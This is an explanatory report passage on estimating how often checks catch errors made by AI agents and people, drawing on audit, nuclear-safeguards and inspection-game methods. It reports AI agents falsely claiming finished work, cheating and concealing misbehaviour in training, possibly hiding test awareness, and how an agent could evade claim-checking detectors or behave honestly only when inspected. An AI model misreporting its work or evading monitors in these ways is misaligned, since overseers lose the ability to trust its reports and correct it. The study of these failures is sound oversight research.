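Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents learn during training to overclaim. Developers train a model partly by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader reads only the final report, a confident claim that the job is finished may score better than an honest admission that it isn't. Each such score makes the model more likely to report success.

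The same habit could form even if the grader never rewarded a false report. On easy training tasks, an agent that claims to have finished usually has, so a model rewarded for finishing and a model rewarded for claiming to finish would behave alike. They would differ only on long or tedious jobs, where finishing takes much more work than claiming to have finished.

OpenAI has supported part of this account, attributing false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. A finding from OverclaimBench also fits: agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents were just losing count of a few files, false claims should be more common among the nearly complete reviews.

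Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause, however, and the one remedy they discuss is hard to judge. OpenAI reported that it reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later, and 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with tasks that an agent can do and leaves unfinished. Without a version of GPT-5.6 that was not trained this way, nobody can say how much worse the reports would have been.

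### When visible misconduct is reassuring

METR (2026) found the misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had detected this and told METR. METR argued that OpenAI would therefore probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as a model seeking power or pretending to share its developers' goals. It partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Penalizing a model for what it writes there gives it an incentive to leave out its intentions.

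METR's argument depends on dangerous conduct being about as easy to detect as ordinary cheating. The detected cases can't show that, just as the exposed cover-ups at nuclear plants can't show how many others succeeded. The argument is stronger as a comment on OpenAI's practices than as an estimate of how much OpenAI's monitoring misses.

If a later model shows no sign of concealment, it may have stopped concealing, or it may conceal without leaving a trace in its reasoning. This problem has already come up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, a safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it was being tested. It may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized them without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain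 of thought reveals about potential misbehaviour.

Improvements measured from files are less ambiguous. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did better than older models. The judge compared the model's papers with its code and results, so the model could not have passed merely by withholding its reasoning.

### Which inputs an analyst can take from these data

OverclaimBench comes closest to supplying a human error probability for an agent. On these five jobs, the probability of leaving at least one file unread was 0.679, and the probability that the report gave no warning of it was 0.804. Multiplying them gives the probability that a review is incomplete and the reader isn't told:

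0.679 × 0.804 ≈ 0.546

An analyst can use this product without knowing the agent's intentions. The second factor is also the miss probability of a check that consists only of reading the report. It is 0.80 for a reader who takes silence to mean that the review was complete. A stricter reader, who consults the log unless the report explicitly claims full coverage, would miss only the false claims, which lowers the probability to 0.53. Both values apply to long reviews of this kind, and other jobs would need new measurements.

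When the agent reviewed work containing planted defects that nobody had tried to hide, its probability of missing a defect was about 0.50 overall and 0.32 when it had touched every file. The second figure is close to the 0.34 for nurses checking medicines alone, though the tasks have little in common.

The formula for hidden errors also needs the share of errors that the agent notices and the share of those that it hides. None of these studies measures either. The 80.4 percent includes both gaps that the agent never noticed and gaps that it may have hidden, so an analyst who used it as the hidden share would be counting every unmentioned file as deliberately hidden. The incident reports show that some models in training hid errors they had noticed, but not what share they hid.

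The studies of real sessions are more useful for deciding what to check than for supplying numbers for a formula. The 37 percent of reports with a false or unsupported claim did not necessarily describe failed jobs, since an agent can do the work properly and misdescribe a detail. To calculate a probability of harm from that figure, an analyst would also need to know how many of those claims someone relied on and what happened when they did.

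## Can AI systems be credited with catching their own or each other's errors?

Researchers have begun to apply ideas from human reliability analysis and human safety practice to AI. Only one of three recent proposals leads to a recovery credit, and in that one the AI checks a person. Much other work uses AI to improve the analysis of human error. For example, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) discusses AI that updates human error probabilities as conditions change.

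*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) recommends THERP for estimating the errors of people who develop and operate AI systems. It also defines an AI Resilience Index, the recovery rate divided by the frequency of failures. Recovery here means getting a failed service running again, so the index doesn't measure how many errors anyone catches.

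In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) examine the agent's own errors by looking for an AI equivalent of each of twelve established causes of human error. The equivalent of fatigue, for example, is a task that needs more context than the agent can process. They compare false reports with the effect of pressure on people. An agent given a five-step cyber-attack may succeed after completing only steps one and five, then report that it completed all five. They suggest adding "critic" agents to look for dangerous plans, but don't give a probability that a critic would miss one.

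Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calculates that if a laboratory researcher misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30 percent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of hazards get past both. The reduction from 20 to 6 percent is a checking credit of 3.3. This assumes that their errors are independent, although Radpour warns that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind. With THERP's moderate dependence the credit would be 2.5, and with high dependence 1.5. A clinical study that Radpour cites found that diagnostic errors fell from 22 to 12 percent with AI support, a factor of 1.8.

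### Rereading the work

When no person is checking an agent's work, the simplest check is to ask the agent to review it. In 2024 Huang and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested newer models on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Reviewers listed the defects they found, and a program matched their lists against the 150 planted errors.

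| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Miss probability | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 0.72 | 26.2% |
| Claude, same session, second review | 22.7% | 0.77 | 21.0% |
| Claude, new session | 27.1% | 0.73 | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 0.76 | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 0.60 | 27.5% |

A miss probability of 0.72 gives a credit of 1.4. The second review found fewer of the errors than the first and raised more false alarms. Giving Claude a new session, without the conversation that produced the work, made little difference.

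All the reviewers in the table did badly at finding omissions. In new sessions, Claude found 48 percent of factual errors but only 19 percent of missing functions. GPT-5.4, when it also had the original request, found 58 percent of factual errors and 21 percent of missing functions. Allwood's participants likewise caught few of their own skipped steps.

The broad result, that reviewers missed most of the errors, is more reliable than the exact percentages. Song did not check the matching program by hand, and the program could credit a finding that only named the right line. It may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because many of Claude's reviews were in English and the reference list was in Korean. The models date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

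### Testing the work

None of Song's reviewers received test results. Such outside feedback can prompt an agent to look for its own errors. Yang and colleagues describe a real coding session in which an agent reported a fix to ensure that a program's database tables existed. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the developer complained. It then found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, which it could have seen earlier by rereading the code.

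A software test can miss the broken part, like the pump test that bypasses the valve. In another case, an agent started a plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the developer that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt.

Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent had admitted the error, so a correction rate can't be estimated from them. An analyst should therefore base the credit on what the particular test can reveal, and give little credit for rereading alone.

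### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy.

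Kim and colleagues' 60 percent covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a miss probability. An analyst needs to know how often the second model errs when the first has erred.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often more recent models err together. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which response was better in 400 pairs for which the researchers had a reference answer. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong with probability 0.64, which was 7.7 times its usual rate of about 0.083.

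Suppose one of these models does the work and another checks it. Over 400 pairs, the first makes about 33 errors. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss about 3 of them, but at a rate of 0.64 it would miss about 21.

P(both wrong, if independent) = 0.083 × 0.083 ≈ 0.007

P(both wrong, as measured) = 0.083 × 0.64 ≈ 0.053

The credit falls from 12 to 1.6. By the measure Yang and Park used for reactor operators, the degree of dependence is (0.64 − 0.083) / (1 − 0.083) = 61 percent, which is above THERP's high level.

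Some of this dependence comes from questions that are hard for all the leading models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for that difficulty, the average correlation between the errors of six such models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. The adjustment helps explain the dependence but doesn't make the checker any better, since the checker still misses errors on questions that are hard for both models.

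Wrong reference answers could also make accurate models appear to err together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this possibility for small models answering estimation questions. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between repeated answers from one model. An audit flagged possibly wrong reference answers for 5.5 percent of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3 percent. Hossain and colleagues' result may be more sensitive to such mistakes because their models rarely disagreed with the reference answers.

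### Adding more models

Using a panel of models helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another to nine models from seven families. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

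effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more models could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 51 may be matters of opinion, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many questions on which people disagreed.

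The number of effective votes measures how much information a panel provides, not how many errors it misses, so an analyst should not put 2.18 into an event tree as a checking credit.

A weaker model can be a more useful checker if it makes different errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested small open-weight models (which anyone can download) that picked the wrong response about a third of the time. Their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. These figures imply that such a model would miss roughly 45 percent of a leading model's errors, instead of 64 percent. But in 400 pairs, it would catch 18 errors and dispute about 120 correct answers, and someone would have to sort out the disputes.

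Song's experiment shows a more modest benefit from changing the model. In the first set of reviews, Claude, working in a new session, missed 94 of the 150 planted errors. Adding another Claude session reduced the number that both missed to 86, a credit of 1.1, while adding GPT-5.4 reduced it to 65, a credit of 1.4. But GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer. It found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude sessions together, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The mixed pair's advantage may therefore come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its being a different model.

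### Judges that rely on the agent's own account

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' work. Shared errors make such judges overrate the models they grade. Kim and colleagues found that each judge they tested overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. In one of Goel and colleagues' comparisons, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent.

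An AI judge can also go wrong by relying on surface signs of success, such as confident closing language. Advani found this reliance in a 2026 workshop study, cited by Yang and colleagues, that compared agents' completion signals with the actual outcomes of their tasks. A judge that relies on such signs is like the shift supervisor who confirmed that the operator had signed the form.

Training can make this worse. In a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, one model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. Yang and colleagues report that it began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

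Confident language doesn't fool every judge. Yang and colleagues also cite tests by Zheng and colleagues in which a fixed persuasive response with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons. An analyst would need to test the particular judge on both successful tasks and failed tasks with confident reports.

### Comparing claims with the activity record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra and compares an agent's complete report with the record of the work that led up to it. It picks out the claims it can check, looks for the relevant evidence, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and reasons. Its checks follow patterns of false claims that the researchers had found in earlier cases, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program.

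For example, one agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down the page. The saved code used a "Load more" button instead, and FaithDetector detected the difference.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

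| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Miss probability | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The F1 score for a class of claims combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes. FaithDetector scored 88.91 percent on unfaithful claims and 97.21 percent on faithful ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 93.06 percent. Half of the result therefore depends on recognizing faithful claims, which were about four times as common and easier to classify correctly.

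The correct miss probability comes from recall on unfaithful claims. The results imply that there were about 480 of these claims, of which FaithDetector missed about 60 and the simple request about 195. The resulting miss probabilities give checking credits of 7.7 for FaithDetector and 2.5 for the simple request. Subtracting macro-F1 from 100 percent would instead give miss probabilities of 0.07 and 0.20, about half the real values.

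A credit of 7.7 is much better than anything Song's reviewers achieved, but the tasks differ. FaithDetector checks for false statements about the work, so it would not flag defective work that an agent describes accurately. The figure also leaves out claims that the annotators could not settle from the record. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations and matching may share errors with the detector.

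The reports came from ordinary coding sessions, so the 0.13 is a value of q, the probability of missing an undisguised error. Some of the false claims may have been deliberate, but the test did not separate them from honest mistakes. An agent trying to hide an error could word its claims to be literally true. It could also leave the problem out, as agents did with many of the unread files in OverclaimBench, which might give a detector that checks claims nothing to flag. Yang and colleagues add that training agents against an imperfect detector might teach them to evade it. To estimate q_h, researchers would need reports from agents with a reason to evade the detector.

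### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to remove the reward for hiding errors. In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at the company describe fine-tuning GPT-5 Thinking to admit, when asked, where its latest response had broken instructions or policies. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that training rewards this confession only for honesty. If the model admits to cheating on a test, it earns more reward for the confession and loses none for the original answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added the confession step 25 percent of the time.

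Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers' comparison to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained by behaving badly. This arrangement goes further than the protection that airlines and the Dutch chemical plant offered their staff, because it rewards the model for admitting what it did as well as not punishing it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI put the average probability of a "false negative" at 4.4 percent. A false negative here means that the model disobeyed its instructions and then did not confess. The percentage is a share of all the test runs, including those in which the model behaved well. The miss probability is the share of disobedient runs without a confession:

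P(no confession, given disobedience) = 0.044 / P(disobedience)

If the model disobeyed in half of the runs, it failed to confess in about 9 percent of the runs where it disobeyed, and that figure rises to 44 percent if it disobeyed in only a tenth of the runs. Using 0.044 as the rate of failing to confess after disobeying would assume that the model disobeyed in every run.

Confession training can reduce h, the share of noticed errors that an agent hides. It helps less with errors that the agent never notices, as when a model approves a defective proof because it misreads the faulty step. The training also depends on a grader that can distinguish an honest confession from a plausible but incomplete one, since otherwise it will reward the incomplete one. A confession is still the agent's own account, so an analyst should treat it as self-report and keep the checks that use other evidence.

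### Human reviewers

People still decide whether to accept much of this work, often based on the agent's report. Yang and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers described overseeing agents after the fact, through outputs, explanations and summaries of changes. They also cite a study by Ferdowsi and colleagues in which a participant relied on a comment in AI-generated code that described behaviour the code did not have.

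None of this gives the probability that a human reviewer will miss an error. To measure it, researchers would have to plant errors in agents' work and reports, as they did with medicines in the nursing trials.

After a developer objected, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity in the cases Yang and colleagues could trace. Some developers had discovered the error by running the software themselves. One rebuilt a program after the agent reported a fix, tried it on new data and found it still broken. Someone who read only the agent's summary would have lacked this independent evidence.

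Yang and colleagues recommend checking reports routinely instead of waiting until something looks suspicious, and concentrating on the claims a team relies on when deciding what to merge, deploy or build on. A false claim that passes the first review may never be checked again, because the next developer or agent to take over the job will probably read the report instead of retracing the work.

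## How can detection be calculated when the records may be false?

Comparing an agent's claims with its activity record is useful only if nobody has altered the record. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors routinely face this problem because the organization they examine also keeps the records. Auditors mainly respond by changing what evidence they collect. Nuclear inspectors also calculate a probability of detection, without estimating how likely anyone is to cheat.

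### How auditors treat fraud

Audit risk is the probability that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious misstatement. The exam-preparation site PastPaperHero gives the usual model:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone the accounts are to misstatement before anyone checks them. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct a misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. These three risks follow the same structure as the valve's event tree, with an error probability followed by two chances of recovery.

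An auditor can use the model to decide how much checking to do. In an invented example, she will accept an audit risk of 0.05 and estimates inherent risk at 0.5 and control risk at 0.4. Detection risk, the probability that her procedures miss a misstatement, can then be at most 0.25. But if the managers falsified the accounts themselves, they could override the controls, which raises control risk to 1. They could also prepare documents to satisfy her, which might raise detection risk to 0.8. With the same inherent risk, audit risk is then 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times what she intended.

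In July 2025, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised ISA 240, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*. The revised standard defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. A technician who signs falsely to escape blame arguably fits that definition, although she falls outside the nuclear handbook's idea of malevolence.

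Under the standard, auditors must recognize that they are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely still to miss fraud by managers. Procedures that detect error may not detect fraud. In the notation used for the valve, q_h is larger than q, although the standard gives no value for either.

Auditors therefore have to take some steps that would be unnecessary if all misstatements were honest. They make part of their testing unpredictable and examine the journal entries through which managers could override controls. They compare earlier accounting estimates with later outcomes to look for bias. They must investigate if staff give inconsistent answers or a document may not be authentic. According to an IAASB fact sheet, they must also learn how the company's whistleblower programme works and, before finishing, reconsider whether they have enough evidence about fraud.

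The fact sheet adds that the board removed wording that could undermine scepticism. According to Ciferi, a website on auditing, this wording was the principle that auditors may accept records as genuine. Auditors still don't have to authenticate every invoice. The accountancy firm Crowe stresses that the revision does not turn an audit into a forensic investigation.

Nobody can yet say whether the revision will expose more fraud, because it applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The UK version, FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, has the same start date. One discouraging sign from earlier practice, reported by Ciferi, is that the AFM (the Dutch financial markets regulator) found audit teams had not adapted their procedures to the fraud risks they had identified.

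### Books that balance and stores that don't

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to detect whether anyone has diverted material that could be used in weapons. In its statistical manual for inspectors, the IAEA (1982) acknowledges that wrong entries often have innocent causes. But inspectors plan as if someone falsified them to hide a diversion, because an inspection that can detect deliberate falsification can also detect honest mistakes.

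An example in the manual shows why inspectors need both the books and their own measurements. A plant starts a period with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800, so 700 should remain, but someone has removed 100. If the books record the true stock of 600, the balance is 100 units short. If they record 700, they balance, but an inspector who measures the stock finds 100 fewer. If the thief overstates shipments by 20 and the remaining stock by 30, the balance is 50 short and the measurements differ from the books by another 50. The two gaps always add up to 100, provided the inspector measures everything without error.

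The sum stays at 100 only for material the inspector has a chance to measure. The IAEA points out that material nobody presents for inspection is not safeguarded. The Boeing door plug, which had no removal record, escaped inspection in a similar way.

### How large a sample finds a false record

Inspectors seldom have time to measure everything, so they draw a random sample. Let N be the number of items, d the number of falsified ones and n the size of the sample. One falsified item escapes the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − 1 items remain, of which N − n − 1 are outside the sample, so another falsified item escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing in this way gives

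P(all d escape) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

None of these d factors is larger than 1 − n/N, so the whole product is at most (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that expression equal to β, the accepted chance of missing all d, and solving for n gives the IAEA's approximation:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose a plant has 200 signed job sheets, five of them false, and will accept a 10 percent chance of finding none of the false ones. Then β^(1/d) = 0.1^(1/5) = 0.631, and n = 200 × (1 − 0.631) = 73.8, so the inspector draws 74 sheets and checks the equipment for each one. The exact product gives a 9.6 percent chance of missing all five with 74 sheets and just over 10 percent with 73. The approximation always errs towards a larger sample. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* puts the excess at no more than three items in any case relevant to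 safeguards.

The required sample size depends heavily on d, the number of false sheets. The inspector would have to draw 180 of the 200 sheets to have the same chance of finding a single false one, but only 22 if 20 were false. Random sampling is therefore good at exposing habitual false signing but can easily miss an isolated false signature.

For nuclear material, inspectors can work out d from the amount whose theft they want to detect. In one of the IAEA's examples, a store holds 12,000 items of 20 kg of uranium each, and that amount is 1,500 kg. A thief who wants to falsify as few records as possible has to empty 75 items, so d is 75. A sample of 470 items, about 4 percent of the store, would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

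Spreading the theft over several stores doesn't help the thief if the inspectors choose each store's sample by this formula. The IAEA's manual works through three ways of spreading 1,500 kg over seven groups of items, and the overall chance of escaping detection stays below 5 percent in all three. It also compares the formula with a game-theoretic calculation, in which the thief chooses the best place to cheat and the inspector chooses the best response. For the two largest groups, that calculation gives samples of 479 and 477, compared with 470 and 475 from the simpler formula.

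This scheme counts finding one false item as detection. How to respond is a separate decision, but correcting only that item would waste most of the information. The coroner in the Najib Naagi case reasoned in the same way about the support worker's other entries.

### When the inspector looks and still misses it

So far, the inspector has recognized every false sheet in the sample. If he misses a hidden error with probability q_h, each false sheet has two ways to escape: it can be left out of the sample, or he can draw it and be taken in. The chance that all d escape is then approximately

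[1 − (n/N)(1 − q_h)]^d

| q_h | All five escape a sample of 74 | All five escape a check of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The bottom row uses the value assumed earlier for a checker who relies on the technician's paperwork. Even if he rereads all 200 sheets, he will probably find none of the five. To meet the 10 percent target again, the inspector has to divide the original sample size by 1 − q_h. That means 148 sheets if q_h is 0.5, and no sample is large enough if q_h exceeds 0.63.

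The formula also assumes that his misses are independent. If all five sheets rely on the same forged certificate, he may accept all of them or none. In that case, with q_h at 0.5, the chance that he catches none of the five in a sample of 74 rises from 0.36 to about 0.55.

Nuclear inspectors calculate the chance of missing a shortfall from the accuracy of their instruments. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that flags an item if its measured content is more than three standard deviations below the declared amount. For an instrument with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the paper's formula gives a 13 percent chance of detecting that a tenth of the contents is missing. The chance rises to 50 percent when 15 percent is missing and to over 99 percent when a quarter is missing.

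A thief can take a lot from a few items or a little from many. The inspector will recognize a large loss if he happens to choose one of those items, but he may measure an item with a small loss without noticing anything. Bevill and colleagues calculate the detection probability for each number of items the thief might take from and report the lowest, assuming the thief will find it too.

They apply this to an invented but realistic enrichment plant. The thief's best plan has only an 11.2 percent chance of being detected. It gets about four-fifths of the required material by removing 59.8 kg from the enriched stock, slightly less than the 60 kg in a single cylinder. The inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so their chance of choosing any particular one is 8.8 percent, however accurate their instruments are.

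### Why predictable checks lose value

All of these calculations assume that the thief does not know which items the inspector will choose. Suppose a technician has left two valves shut and has time to open only one before the inspection, and the inspector can visit only one. If she knows that he always visits valve A, she opens A and leaves B shut, and he never catches her. If he chooses A with probability 0.7, she still leaves B shut, and he catches her with probability 0.3. He does best by tossing a coin, which raises the probability to 0.5 whichever valve she leaves shut. With N equally important jobs and time to inspect n of them, the same reasoning gives every job a probability n/N of being inspected.

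*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a game between ticket inspectors and passengers on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the inspectors check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, they would check 5 percent of passengers. Passengers then pay the same on average whether or not they buy a ticket.

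In the model, fines just cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's real inspection rate was close to the model's, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines brought in only about half of that cost. Avenhaus suggests that this is partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors and get away in time, so even checks scheduled at random were not random for them.

Avenhaus also works out when inspection deters cheating. Let G be what someone gains by cheating undetected and L what she loses if the inspector catches her. Honesty is her best choice if

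P(the inspector misses it) < L / (L + G)

If the loss is nine times the gain, any chance of detection above 10 percent is enough. A plant that physically re-inspects one job in eight would exceed that if its inspectors rarely missed anything. If they only reread the paperwork for those jobs, with q_h at 0.9, the chance of detection would be about 1 percent.

The same inequality suggests a drawback to punishing honest errors. Punishment makes hiding an error more attractive, so it raises G. If G triples while L stays the same, the plant needs a detection probability above 25 percent instead of 10 percent. The exact figures mean little because they assume that a frightened technician acts by calculation, but the predicted increase in hiding agrees with what maintenance engineers reported about fear.

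Inspectors can safely announce how often they will inspect, as long as they don't reveal when. In one of Avenhaus's models, an inspector who publicly commits to a strategy induces the other side to behave legally. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) finds the same for a random schedule with a fixed number of inspections, but only while some remain. If a plant announces three random inspections a year and the third happens in August, staff can predict that there will be no more that year.

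### What a clean re-inspection can show

To apply these methods to checking credit, a plant can pick completed jobs at random and inspect the equipment, using evidence that the original worker and checker did not produce. The share of jobs found wrong estimates the rate of uncaught errors without the analyst needing to know how many errors people noticed or hid.

Often the inspectors will find nothing. If a fraction r of the jobs are wrong, n independent inspections all come up clean with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence. For small r, the solution is approximately

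r ≤ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean inspections, the plant can therefore say that no more than about 1 percent of its jobs contain an uncaught error. That is a weak result for equipment this reliable. In the example where the technician hides a quarter of the errors she notices, the true rate was 1 in 500, and 300 inspections would more likely than not find nothing. It would take about 1,500 clean inspections to rule out a rate of 1 in 500, and 15,000 to support the honest estimate of 1 in 5,000.

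If the inspectors can themselves miss a hidden error, the bound becomes 3/[n(1 − q_h)].

| Method of re-inspection | Assumed q_h | Upper bound after 300 clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the flow | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| Looking at the valve from a distance | 0.5 | 2% |
| Rereading the job sheet | 0.9 | 10% |

A plant could reread its job sheets every year, find nothing wrong, and still have an uncaught error in one job out of ten.

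### What planted errors measure

Planting errors is a faster way to measure a check than waiting for real ones. If a checker finds all of 60 planted errors, his miss probability is at most 0.05 by the same bound. To support a value of 0.01, which THERP allows for checks that take active work, he would have to find all of 300 planted errors.

These figures describe q, because people who plant ordinary errors don't hide them. In the running example, a checker could catch 90 percent of these planted errors and still miss half of the real errors that reach him, because half of those are hidden.

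A plant that measures q_h by inserting disguised errors has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose checkers miss 30 percent of errors behind one disguise, 60 percent behind another and 90 percent behind a third. The average is 60 percent, but a technician who knows how the checkers work would choose the third disguise. Bevill and colleagues take the worst case for the same reason. Even the worst result covers only the disguises the plant thought to test.

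The bound also fails if the person or AI agent doing the work can tell when an inspection is coming. Let w be the probability that the person or agent recognizes an inspected job and reports honestly because of it. Inspectors see misreporting at only (1 − w) times its usual rate, so the bound for ordinary work rises to 3/[n(1 − w)]. If w is 0.9, 300 clean inspections rule out only rates above 10 percent. If w is 1, clean inspections provide no evidence about the rate in ordinary work, however many there are.

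Inspectors usually don't know w, and they can't infer it from how often an agent mentions being tested, as the ambiguous results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Choosing which jobs to inspect is safer once the agent has finished and reported, because nothing then distinguishes those jobs from the others during the work. Developers can keep the activity records of all real jobs in storage the agent can't write to, and draw the sample later. A plant can do the same with signed job sheets. This doesn't fix a test built from artificial tasks, because an agent may recognize such a task from its content.

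### Should analysts put a number on deliberate acts?

Random inspection can limit the rate of uncaught errors, but predicting that rate still requires a value for h, the share of noticed errors that people hide. An older dispute about terrorism concerns whether anyone should estimate such values. After 2001 the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear engineering and calculated risk as the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds times its consequences. Ezell and colleagues defended this method in 2010, arguing that probabilities for attacks depend on current knowledge just as they do for engineered systems.

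Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers can learn things the analyst doesn't know and can react to the analysis. For example, if an attacker sees the experts' ranking of five attacks by likelihood and avoids the top two, the ranking becomes wrong.

Secrecy doesn't remove the problem. In another of their examples, attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either could kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so a conventional analysis would protect only against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting against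 both saves 576,000.

Past records can also mislead. Brown and Cox imagine data in which attack A succeeded 46 percent of the time and attack B only 11 percent. Yet elite attackers succeeded 91 percent of the time with B and 50 percent with A, while ordinary attackers succeeded 10 percent of the time with B and 5 percent with A. A looked more dangerous only because elite attackers had nearly always chosen it. A plant that ranks its checks by past catch rates could make the same mistake, because those rates depend on which errors people let reach each check.

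Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't allow for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample doesn't show how large the error usually is, so Ezell's point about scale still has some force.

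Brown and Cox also cite a government system for predicting political crises. Its developers found that a naive model, which mostly assumed that existing conflicts would continue, nearly met their accuracy targets but missed every new conflict. A model that assumes every technician is honest could be equally accurate, since it would be right about nearly every job, but it would miss every cover-up.

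A technician who hides an error is a much less formidable opponent than a terrorist. She hasn't read the plant's risk assessment and didn't plan the error, so her behaviour may be regular enough to estimate roughly. But she knows what the checker looks at, so q_h can change as soon as the plant changes its checks, and an old estimate may no longer apply.

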